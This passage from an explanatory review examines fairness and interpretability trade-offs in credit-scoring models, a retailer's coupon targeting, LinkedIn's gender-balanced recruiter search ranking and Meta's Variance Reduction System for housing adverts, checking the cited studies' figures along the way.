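The two aims can conflict when a lender considers a new input, such as applicants' records of paying utility bills. Caro and colleagues simulated 81 possible inputs and found many that widened the gap in approval rates but narrowed the gap in accuracy. They propose that a regulator set an exchange rate, $w$, and allow an input if

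$$\text{increase in approval gap} \le w \times \text{decrease in accuracy gap}$$

An input that widens the approval gap by 0.5 percentage points and narrows the accuracy gap by 1.2 would be acceptable if $w$ is at least 0.42. A regulator that looks only at approval rates in effect sets $w$ to zero. The simulation shows that such conflicts are possible, but it doesn't measure how common they are among real inputs. To apply the rule, a lender would also need to know applicants' race and sex, and to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Caro and colleagues suggest small randomised trials to estimate repayment.

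Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, estimated the cost of closing this kind of accuracy gap between neighbourhoods. They used credit records from 2000 to 2021 for a random sample of US consumers, and assumed that a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. With a single cut-off, a lender would approve 91% of creditworthy people in most areas, but only 85% in areas where the median income is below 80% of the regional median.

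Lowering the cut-off in the poorer areas until the two rates matched reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%. Replacing logistic regression with a machine-learning model raised profit by about 1%, so a lender that made both changes would come out ahead. The 2025 version of *One threshold doesn't fit all* reaches the same conclusion. But a lender that would have adopted the machine-learning model anyway still loses the 0.6%.

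That figure is also uncertain. The study reports that the lower cut-off would approve 96 more people who repay and 18 more who default for every 1,000 people in the poorer areas. By the study's own profit formula, these extra approvals would produce a gain of 24 units (96 − 4 × 18), which contradicts the reported loss.

The law does not list neighbourhood income as a protected characteristic, but lenders generally avoid using location because it is closely related to race. Meursault and colleagues think it is unclear whether separate cut-offs by area would be legal, and suggest trying them in special purpose credit programs like the one Upstart proposed.

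### Reasons to keep the ban

The ban is easy to enforce because an examiner can check a model's inputs for race and sex much more easily than work out why a lender is using them. In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), the law professor Andrew Selbst warned that changing the law would let bad actors add these variables and discriminate in ways that are "very hard to police". A lender that knew applicants' sex could, for example, charge more to whichever sex shops around less. Courts have refused to accept market forces as a justification for such price differences, but someone would still have to detect them. The simulations leave out this risk because the lender in them uses sex only to predict repayment.

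The ban on using race protects some of the people Congress meant to protect. The race-aware model in the audit would have refused more Black applicants and charged those it approved more. Coots and colleagues suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much family and friends can help when money is short. If past discrimination is part of the reason, more accurate prices would make Black borrowers pay for its effects. The audit doesn't address this objection because it defines fair prices as prices that match risk.

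The argument is weaker for sex, since women lose from the ban in these studies. Congress could copy the rule for age and let lenders use sex only in women's favour. In the example above, the women would get their loans back and no man would lose his. But a man who was refused a loan would have an obvious complaint if a woman with the same record received one, and the lender could not answer it by pointing to better average accuracy. Selbst also worried about unintended harm to transgender and nonbinary applicants.

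Applicants would have to trust lenders with data on their sex and race, which could leak or be used for other purposes. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) also caution that fairness methods built on demographic data often draw attention away from wider questions of governance and politics. The profit figures don't include these drawbacks, or the value to applicants of knowing that a lender may not judge them by race or sex. Some measured losses from the ban are as small as 0.25% of profit, so even modest harms of this kind could outweigh the lender's gain from lifting it.

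Some of these objections apply less to collecting the data only for testing. Kelley and colleagues think the law should at least allow this, with more accountability for firms in return. US mortgage lenders already have to record applicants' race and sex. For most other loans, collecting this data is banned, so lenders and auditors have to guess it from names and addresses. This makes it harder to find out which applicants are hurt when models can't use race or sex.

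## Simple loan models against complex ones

Requiring that people be able to understand a loan model limits the model's form, whereas banning the use of race or sex limits which facts it can use. Lenders have a practical reason to prefer simple models. The law requires them to explain why they refused an applicant, and the true reasons are easier to find in a scorecard than in hundreds of decision trees. Estimates of how much accuracy lenders lose by using a simple model vary widely, mostly because researchers mean different things by "simple".

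### The FICO home-equity challenge

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a public competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It released about 10,000 anonymised records of homeowners who had applied for a credit line secured on their home. Entrants had to use the 23 inputs in each record to predict whether the person would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

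Rudin and her co-authors entered a model that people could follow, and it won a FICO award. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, explain how it works. They sorted the 23 inputs into ten themes, such as late payments and length of credit history. Within each theme, the model gives points for each input and converts the total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities into one:

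$$r_k = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{p \in \text{theme } k} f_p(x_p)\Big), \qquad r = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k r_k\Big)$$

Here $f_p(x_p)$ is the number of points for input $p$, $r_k$ is the probability from theme $k$, $\alpha_k$ is that theme's weight, and $b_k$ and $b$ are constants. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

The points go up in steps. One input is an external risk score, where a higher number means a safer borrower. Everyone with a recorded score starts at −1.094 points. A score below 81 adds 0.768 points, and scores below 76, 71 and 64 add another 0.595, 0.748 and 0.782. A homeowner with a score of 78 therefore gets −0.326 points, and one with a score of 33 gets 1.799. Chen and colleagues allowed no negative steps, so a worse score can never make someone look safer. An ordinary machine-learning model has no such constraint and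 might, for example, treat a longer credit history as a sign of higher risk.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC with inputs cut into ranges | AUC with original inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (the award winner) | 73.8% | 0.806 | (not applicable) |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost (a gradient boosting program) | 73.2% | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 | 0.750 |
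| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The accuracy figures are for inputs grouped into ranges. The simple model made about six more correct predictions per 1,000 people than XGBoost. Its AUC varied by about 0.025 between the ten parts of the data used for testing, so the differences between the top four models are little evidence that any one of them is better. Chen and colleagues found that the simple model had a statistically significant lead over random forests and some neural networks, but not over every black-box model.

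Preparing the inputs mattered more than the choice of model. Dividing them into ranges raised the neural network's AUC by 0.05. It also helped XGBoost, which is surprising because its decision trees choose their own ranges. With the original inputs, XGBoost was probably fitting noise, and better settings might also have fixed that.

Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, tested the black boxes more fairly because they tuned several of them on the same data. They compared these models with a traditional scorecard that used 16 inputs. On this scorecard, an external risk score above 81 adds 14 points, a score of 67 or less subtracts 11, and every 20 points double the odds of repayment. The more complex models were only slightly more accurate than the scorecard. The best model was a logistic regression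 that used smooth curves instead of the scorecard's steps, and a person can still read the effect of each input from its curve.

These results may not apply to other loans. About half of the homeowners defaulted, apparently because the data covered people already considered risky. Bücker and colleagues also attribute the scorecard's performance to the tidy data and careful preparation by hand. They expect machine learning to gain a larger advantage as lenders use richer data, such as bank transactions, which would take analysts much longer to prepare.

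Some simple models did much worse. Chen and colleagues also tested the method used by the competition's winning team, which searches for a good set of if-then rules. Its accuracy was 71.1%, but its AUC was only 0.621. A small set of rules sorts people into a few groups and can't rank the people within each group. A lender needs that ranking to move its cut-off or charge riskier borrowers more.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

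Rudin calls it a "myth" that an understandable model must be less accurate, and her reason is model multiplicity. If enough different models predict almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

She also argues that a readable model helps developers improve their data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Most published comparisons use a fixed data set, so they don't measure this benefit.

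Rudin's comparison with COMPAS is a weaker example. Three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it, so it is a poor stand-in for modern machine learning.

Multiplicity makes an accurate simple model likely, but doesn't guarantee one. The argument also weakens as data sets grow, because more data can reveal differences between models that looked equally good on 10,000 records. The FICO challenge is therefore a poor guide for a lender with millions of customers.

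Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. By definition, this rule would not reduce accuracy, but someone would have to decide what "equally well" means, which Upstart and its monitor could not agree on. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators could then see how much accuracy a simpler model would lose in each case.

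### Evidence from larger data sets

Complex models have a clearer advantage in some larger studies. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) found that deep neural networks did substantially better than logistic regression at predicting which consumers would default. The best model combined a neural network with gradient boosting and had an AUC above 0.92 in every period. But some simple models do better than ordinary logistic regression. In the FICO challenge, cutting the inputs into ranges raised logistic regression's AUC by 0.03, so comparing a complex model with the ordinary version can overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a simple model.

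A more elaborate rule-based model performed almost as well as the black boxes on 100,000 Lending Club loans. In *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) report an AUC of 0.923 for their model, 0.930 for the best black box and 0.731 for a single decision tree. However, the inputs included the size of the borrower's last payment, which a lender can't know when deciding whether to make the loan. All three figures are therefore too high, and the gap between the rule-based model and the best black box could be different without that input.

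*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on US mortgages. The machine-learning models predicted default better, and the paper estimates that using them would probably increase approvals in every racial group. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to benefit, and their average interest rates could rise.

A more flexible model can affect groups differently in two ways. It may find real patterns of risk that a simpler model misses, or it may use permitted inputs to infer characteristics the lender has left out, such as race. So if a regulator required simple mortgage models, some people in every group would probably lose access to loans, while some Black and Hispanic borrowers would avoid higher interest rates.

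### A complex model with a five-variable explanation

A regulator could also let the lender keep its complex model and use a simplified summary of the model to control part of its behaviour. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, and the models predicted whether the person would default within 24 months. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the files and tested them on the rest. They assumed the lender would approve anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%.

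The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on five variables. It gives each variable a weight, and the regulator decides what the weights must be. The lender can then use any model whose summary has those weights. Write $f$ for the model the lender would choose freely, $z$ for the five variables and a constant, $\beta_L$ for the weights that summarise $f$, and $\beta_R$ for the weights the regulator requires. The lender's best permitted model is

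$$\hat{f} = f + z^\top(\beta_R - \beta_L)$$

The lender therefore adds a correction based on the five variables and leaves the rest of its model alone.

The regulator also has to choose the five variables. A general explanation uses the ones that best predict repayment, which are mostly records of past trouble with debt. A targeted explanation uses the ones that best predict whether someone belongs to a racial or ethnic minority, such as average credit card limit. The researchers used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a minority, but the loan models did not use this information.

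| Lender's model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error | Improvement on giving everyone the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 | 28% |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted explanation | about 0 | 0.1031 | 21% |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 0.1103 | 15% |

The approval gap is the approval rate for non-minority applicants minus the rate for minority applicants. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of repayment and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.130, and the last column shows how much each model improves on that.

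Both explained models had smaller approval gaps and smaller errors than the simple model. The study's introduction says the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 percentage point, but the detailed results show a fall from 4.5 to 1.8. The simple model that the regulator would have chosen left a gap of 1.0.

Blattner and colleagues call the loss of predictive power from the explanation constraints small. This seems to understate it, since the targeted constraint removed about a quarter of the complex model's improvement on the average, leaving an error of 0.1031, the same as that of a commercial credit score used alone. However, this loss comes from fairness rather than explanation. The regulator in the study wants higher scores for minority applicants than their predicted repayment alone would justify, and the correction moves the predictions in that direction. If the regulator had required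 the weights that the lender's model already had, the error would not have changed.

### What the simple model costs in defaults

A second test in the same study can be used to estimate the additional defaults. The researchers added 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently turned down and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a downturn. In good times, about 13% of the combined group would default.

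For every 1,000 applicants in good times, the lender's unconstrained complex model would approve 780 people who repay and 69 who default. Its simple model would approve 768 who repay and 82 who default. The two models would approve almost the same number of people, but 13 more of those approved by the simple model would default.

If a repaid loan again earns 200 dollars and a default loses 800, the complex model earns about 101,000 dollars and the simple model about 88,000, a relative cost of 13%. If a default lost only as much as a repaid loan earned, the relative cost would be 3.5%. These figures are rough because a real lender would choose its cut-off to suit its own costs, and the assumption that every rejected applicant would repay is unrealistic.

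Most of the simple model's extra error comes from the limit of five variables:

| Model | Variables | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 518 | 0.0934 | 0.867 |
| Logistic regression | 518 | 0.0955 | 0.863 |
| Linear regression | 518 | 0.0959 | 0.860 |
| Commercial credit score | 1 | 0.1031 | 0.843 |
| Linear regression | 5 | 0.1103 | (not reported) |

Switching from boosted trees to linear regression raised the error by 0.0025. Cutting the variables from 518 to five raised it by another 0.0144, or 85% of the total increase. These results are therefore compatible with Rudin's argument. A model that adds up the separate effects of its inputs can be nearly as accurate as a black box, but a model with very few inputs may be much worse. Still, even a small loss of accuracy can matter to a lender. In a simulation by Meursault and colleagues, replacing logistic regression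 with machine learning raised profit by about 1%.

Nobody could follow a formula with 518 variables in full, so a practical interpretable model would fall in between, like Bücker and colleagues' scorecard with 16 inputs. Blattner and colleagues repeated their tests with 10 and 20 variables and still found that complex models with explanations did better than simple ones.

A lender could also use a commercial credit score as one of the few inputs to a simple model. The models in the FICO challenge did something similar with the external risk score, which combines several signs of risk into one number. Using such a score makes a short scorecard more accurate, but it moves some of the complexity into an input that the applicant may not be able to inspect.

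### When a simple model is worth its cost

Blattner and colleagues also worked out when a regulator should insist on a simple model. Write $f_L$ for the lender's ideal model and $f_R$ for the regulator's. If both want good predictions for the same people but disagree about what the scores should be, the regulator does better by allowing a complex model with an explanation when

$$\min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_L - f_R - z^\top\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, E\big[(f_R - z^\top\beta)^2\big]$$

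The left side is the part of their disagreement that the explanation can't capture, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model can't reproduce.

Suppose the best simple model has an average squared distance of 0.010 from the regulator's ideal. The lender's complex model has a distance of 0.006, and the explanation captures 0.004 of it. Only 0.002 remains outside the regulator's control, so the complex model is better. It would be better even if the explanation captured nothing, because 0.006 is less than 0.010. But if the lender's model were 0.030 from the ideal and the explanation captured only 0.010 of that, 0.020 would remain outside the regulator's control, and the regulator should require the simple model.

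On balance, a simple model benefits a regulator concerned about gaps between groups only if that concern is strong and the variables in the explanation are poor predictors of group membership. If the regulator and the lender differ only in which people they care about most, a simple model makes matters worse, because it has to be less accurate for some people to be more accurate for others, while a flexible enough model can be accurate for everyone.

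In the downturn test, the complex model with a targeted explanation had a lower error than the regulator's preferred simple model both in good times (0.125 against 0.133) and in a downturn (0.156 against 0.175). But a lender that could choose its own simple model would have an error of 0.104 in good times. This lender gives downturns a weight of 20%, so its overall error would be 0.123 with its own simple model and 0.131 with the explained complex one. It would prefer its own simple model, even though the regulator would not. The claim that explained complex models are better for both sides depends on comparing them with the simple model the regulator would choose.

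The condition also assumes that the lender wants only accurate predictions and won't use its remaining freedom for anything else. It leaves out other benefits of a simple model, such as helping staff notice mistakes or applicants challenge a decision.

### Explanations that mislead

Rudin objects to black boxes mainly because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong without anyone noticing. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, who can't tell that it is wrong.

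An explanation can also match the model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are related to race. An explanation based on race might match most of its predictions, and a defendant would then hear that the model had used race when it hadn't. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it used a simplified model that included race to criticise COMPAS.

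The explanation that comes with a credit score can leave loan applicants unsure how to improve it. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose score comes with a positive comment about using little credit and a warning about having fewer than five accounts. The person can't tell from these messages whether opening another account would help, but could work it out from a published scorecard.

Chen, Wang and colleagues used their rule-based loan model to check post-hoc explanations. They could read the model's rules, so they knew the true reasons for its predictions, and they found that the explanations were not always correct. Choosing a better explanation method is also difficult because, as Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, researchers have no standard measure for comparing them.

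This objection is stronger for applicants than for the regulator in the credit card study. A refused applicant needs the true reason for one decision. The regulator uses the five-variable summary to limit the model's average behavior, and the limit holds even though the summary leaves out most of the model. The regulator's risk is choosing the wrong five variables. The general explanation captured more of what predicts repayment, but it left a gap of 0.9 percentage points that the targeted explanation closed.

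Complex models can also lose accuracy in everyday use. Rudin points out that if staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With only five inputs, about 5% of surveys would. Some errors won't change the decision, and a lender that takes its data directly from a credit bureau avoids most typing mistakes. But where people enter the data by hand, a test on clean records will overstate a complex model's accuracy.

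### Whether people understand simple models better

A simple model is worth a loss of accuracy only if people understand it better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether they do, using two interpretable and two black-box types of model. Some models identified Portuguese students at risk of failing, and others estimated house prices in King County, Washington, to help tax assessors decide which homes to inspect. Participants saw details of a student or a house and had to predict the model's output. They also had to say which input mattered most to a prediction.

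Participants did not do significantly better with the interpretable models. The best results on both tasks came from people using black boxes, with or without explanations from SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Despite detailed instructions, people shown a decision tree often assumed that the input at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't. Extra information about a model helped participants only when it did not confuse them.

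The black-box and interpretable models had similar overall accuracy, but the black-box models were better at choosing the top 25% of cases. The second measure matters more to a programme that can help only a limited number of people.

Bell and colleagues did not study lending, and their tasks measured only part of what people might want from a simple model. Someone who can't guess a scorecard's output at a glance can still add up the points, find a wrong entry and ask the lender to correct it. The study did not test whether people could do this. It does show that regulators can't assume a model is understandable just because it is a decision tree or a linear formula, so they would need to test it on the people who have to use it.

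## Revenue in live business: a retailer, LinkedIn and Meta

A firm that makes offers at random avoids the missing outcomes that affect most of the loan studies. In late 2003, a retailer that sold mainly electronics mailed a $10-off coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, used the results to estimate how much profit the retailer would lose if it had to choose who gets a coupon by a rule its staff could explain to any customer.

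### A coupon policy in one sentence

Zhang's rule has to fit in a sentence, such as one that sends coupons to customers who live in Chicago and have bought nothing for thirty days. The sentence joins a few conditions with "and", "or" or "one but not both", and can negate any of them. Because the sentence is the whole policy, the retailer can tell a customer who got no coupon the real reason. Zhang concentrates on sentences with at most five conditions, because longer explanations are hard to follow. Requiring a single sentence is stricter than most definitions of an interpretable model, which would allow a long list of rules that a sales assistant could consult but couldn't recite.

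The retailer had about 150 facts about each customer's past purchases. Zhang turned amounts into yes-or-no conditions by asking whether the customer had spent nothing, a little or a lot, where "a lot" means more than the median among people who spent anything. Even 50 facts with three conditions each can form 243 million three-condition sentences. He therefore built the sentence one condition at a time, trying every possible addition at each step. This takes only about 5,400 trials for the same 50 facts, but it can miss the best sentence.

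To estimate a policy's profit, he used the customers whose random assignment happened to match what the policy would have done. Because half of all customers got a coupon, his formula amounts to

$$\text{profit per customer} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,M_i\,(0.45\,Y_i - 0.37\,W_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is what customer $i$ spent in December, and $W_i$ is 1 if the retailer sent them a coupon and 0 if not. $M_i$ is 1 if the policy would have made the same choice and 0 otherwise. Zhang assumed a profit margin of 45% and a postage cost of 37 cents. Each matching customer counts twice, to stand in for a similar customer whose assignment didn't match. Someone who got a coupon and spent $150 therefore adds about $134 to a policy's total if the policy would have sent the coupon, and nothing otherwise.

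Zhang built the policies on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest.

| Policy | Profit per customer (dollars) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the baseline) | 3.03 | 0.24 |
| Sentence with three conditions | 2.80 | 0.27 |
| Causal forest (another black box) | 2.78 | 0.26 |
| Coupon for everyone | 2.42 | 0.23 |

Under the rule in the sentence, the retailer sends coupons to customers who bought a lot at Christmas over the last two years but did not spend a lot in spring, and to customers who spent only a little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

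### How much the sentence costs

The cost of explanation is the profit from the best complex policy minus the profit from the best policy simple enough to explain. Zhang puts it at 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of the baseline's profit. But the retailer would have earned most of that profit by sending everyone a coupon. The neural network earned 61 cents more per customer than that, and the explainable policy gave up more than a third of this gain.

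The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a fairly small number of purchases: only 3.6% of customers bought anything that December. Some of the error cancels, since both policies were tested on the same customers and make the same choice for 76% of them. If the remaining customers spend like the rest, the standard error of the 23-cent difference is roughly 18 cents, and the 95% range runs from a gain of 12 cents to a loss of 58. Zhang found no statistically significant difference between the network and sentences with more than three conditions.

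The 23-cent cost may also be an overestimate. Zhang chose the neural network as the baseline after seeing that it earned the most of the black boxes in the test, and the top performer in a test has usually had some luck. Compared with the causal forest, the sentence would have cost nothing.

The network sent coupons to only about 18% of customers, which saves 30 cents per customer in postage compared with sending them to everyone. The other 31 cents of its advantage would have to come from not sending coupons to people who are less profitable with one. Some people do use coupons on things they would have bought anyway, but chance could also explain part of this gain.

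### Why copying a black box works less well

Zhang also trained a neural network and then found the sentence that best imitated it. This sentence would replace the network, unlike a post-hoc explanation. It earned $2.59 per customer, 21 cents less than the sentence he had fitted directly to the sales data.

A sentence fitted to imitate the network copies the network's mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly sends coupons to new customers and loses 20 cents on each. A sentence that excludes new customers would earn more, but the imitation method counts the disagreement as an error. Fitting the sentence directly to sales favors excluding them. If both methods search every possible sentence on the same data, the direct method can't have a lower estimated profit, because it picks the sentence with the highest estimated profit.

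The 21-cent difference is weaker evidence than this argument. Zhang gave the imitation method only half the data to find its sentence, because it needed the other half to train the network. He also reports that the imitation lowered profit by 53 cents per customer compared with the baseline, but the profits he gives differ by only 44 cents.

### Paying the fine instead

Zhang then asked whether a firm would obey a law that required such explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to information about automated decisions, although lawyers dispute whether these include a right to an explanation. A firm that cares only about money complies if

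$$\text{customers} \times \text{cost of explanation} < \text{chance of a fine} \times \text{size of the fine}$$

Complying costs a firm with 10 million customers $2.3 million. Zhang assumed a 10% chance of a fine of 20 million euros, treated a euro as a dollar, and got an expected fine of $2 million. The firm would therefore keep its black box unless the chance of a fine rose above 11.5%.

The comparison sets one month's lost profit against one fine. If the retailer ran a similar promotion every month, complying would cost $27.6 million a year, which is more than the fine. But a regulator can fine a firm again or order it to stop, and GDPR fines can reach 4% of global revenue if that is more than 20 million euros. The 23-cent estimate is also uncertain. At the low end of the range the firm would gain by complying, and at the high end it would lose $5.8 million a month.

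Zhang's figures also leave out any long-term effects of an explainable policy. Customers may trust the shop more and staff may find the rule easier to apply, but competitors could learn which customers are profitable.

### LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn tested its fairness rule on paying users of the search tool that recruiters use to find people to hire. A model ranks the candidates by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems with Application to LinkedIn Talent Search* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company reordered the results so that men and women appeared in proportion to their numbers among the candidates who met the recruiter's criteria.

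The method fills the list from the top without changing the model. If a share $p$ of the qualified candidates are women, the first $k$ places must include at least $pk$ women, rounded down, and normally no more than $pk$, rounded up. The same limits apply to men. At each place, if either group is about to fall below its minimum, the software takes the highest-scoring candidate from that group. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

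Suppose that 40% of the qualified candidates are women but the model scores every man above every woman. The original list would start with only men. The new list has women in third, fifth, eighth and tenth place, with each group still in order of score.

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the new ranking for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got the old ranking.

| Measure | Old ranking | New ranking |
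|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | (baseline) | within 1%, p > 0.5 |
| Messages that got a positive reply | (baseline) | within 1%, p > 0.5 |

A search counts as representative only if both groups reach their minimum at every place on the list, so it fails if even one woman is ranked one place too low. The skew is the logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the results to its share of qualified candidates, measured for whichever gender does worse in that search. The average skew under the old ranking means that this gender typically had about 77% of the places it should have had, compared with about 99% under the new ranking.

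LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters worldwide. The small loss probably has the same explanation as in the public programmes Rodolfa and colleagues studied, since many searches find plenty of good candidates. Some candidates of the better-placed gender still moved down the list and may have heard from fewer recruiters.

### What "no significant change" can rule out

According to the study's abstract, the improvement came "without affecting the business metrics". The introduction makes the more cautious claim that the metrics did not change by a statistically significant amount. A p-value above 0.5 means that, if the ranking had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. This result is consistent with no harm to the metrics, but also with harm too small for the test to detect.

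The range of plausible effects depends on the standard error, which the results table omits. If messages fell by 1% and the p-value was just over 0.5, the standard error would be about 1.5% and the 95% range would run from a fall of 3.9% to a rise of 1.9%. If they fell by 0.1%, the range could be as narrow as a fall of 0.4% to a rise of 0.2%. Both cases are consistent with the published figures.

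The size of the test gives a rough idea of which is more likely. Suppose that 300,000 recruiters took part, half in each group, and that the standard deviation of messages per recruiter was twice the average. The standard error of the difference would be

$$2 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{150{,}000} + \frac{1}{150{,}000}} \approx 0.73\%$$

Such a test would detect a 2% fall about 80% of the time, but a 0.5% fall only about 10% of the time. To detect the smaller fall as reliably, LinkedIn would need 16 times as many recruiters or a less variable measure. The test is therefore good evidence against a large loss of activity, but it can't rule out a 0.5% loss, which would be worth $5 million a year to a business with $1 billion in annual revenue.

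Messages are also only an early sign of what recruiters pay for. A recruiter who makes slightly worse hires might take months to notice and cancel a subscription a year later. The two groups of recruiters were also writing to the same candidates. If women became slower to reply because they were getting more messages, recruiters with the old ranking would have got slower replies too, and the comparison would not show this effect.

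### Meta's housing adverts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed how it delivers adverts because of a lawsuit. In June 2022, the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when choosing who saw housing adverts. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

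Adverts on Facebook compete in an automatic auction each time there is a space to fill, and Meta's software usually bids on the advertiser's behalf. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how the new system adjusts these bids. It compares the people an advertiser has chosen to target with the people who have seen the advert so far:

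$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\,\text{eligible share}_g - \text{delivered share}_g\,\right|$$

If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but 60% of the views, the variance is 10%, the share of views that would have to move from women to men. People who see more adverts in general count for more in the eligible share. When the variance is too high, the system changes the advert's bids for some users so that it wins more auctions for the group that has seen it too little. The part that sets the bids isn't given any individual's sex or race. It uses a numerical summary of each user and the advert's running totals, to which Meta adds random noise for privacy. For race, the totals are based on estimates from surnames and postcodes.

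The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, the variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of adverts, and the variance by estimated race had to be 10% or less for 81.0%.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, confirmed that the system met the agreed standards. In its own report, Guidehouse found no difference between Meta's results and its recalculation of them. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so it mainly checked Meta's arithmetic.

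Meta could also meet the targets while doing little for the people the system is meant to help. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the targets count views rather than people. If men and women each made up half of the eligible audience, an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance. The targets also count small and large adverts equally. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most views unadjusted. The paper doesn't claim that Meta has done this.

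Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* page, dated January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the last from late 2024.

### Who paid for Meta's system

Imana and colleagues measured the cost by buying adverts. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts for hair products, golf, universities, insurance and financial services. In each pair, they labelled one advert as housing, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabelled. Each advert had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include each person's race and sex.

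The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, the labelled adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. Both figures measure the same loss, because with a fixed budget, reaching 9.8% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%.

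Advertisers and users bore this cost. An advertiser with $20 to spend still paid Meta about $20, but fewer people saw the advert. The researchers expected Meta to show the advert for the hair product mainly to Black women. In four of the six pairs for that product, the system narrowed the gap between the groups being compared but showed the advert to fewer people in both.

The results are evidence that the system has a cost, but the exact percentages, including the 12%, are uncertain. The whole experiment cost only about $1,440, and the two adverts in each pair went to different people so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Any other effect of the housing label would also be counted as an effect of the system.

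Fairness may not require that cost. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate advert for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. They did not propose it as a finished replacement, and ordinary advertisers usually couldn't do it because they don't know their audience's race. Meta could do it for them using its existing estimates of race.

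Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advert as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one advert with three repeats, but it suggests that Meta applied the system much more weakly where there was no court oversight.

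### Why firms' own figures may look too good

LinkedIn reported no measurable cost from its own test, while outsiders found a cost at Meta. The two systems are too different for this to prove anything about the companies' honesty. But firms choose which of their tests to publish, and a fairness test that went badly is awkward to announce, because customers and courts would learn that the firm knew about a disparity, had a way to reduce it and decided not to. A firm that finds a large cost will probably also drop the method, so it will have no new product to write about.

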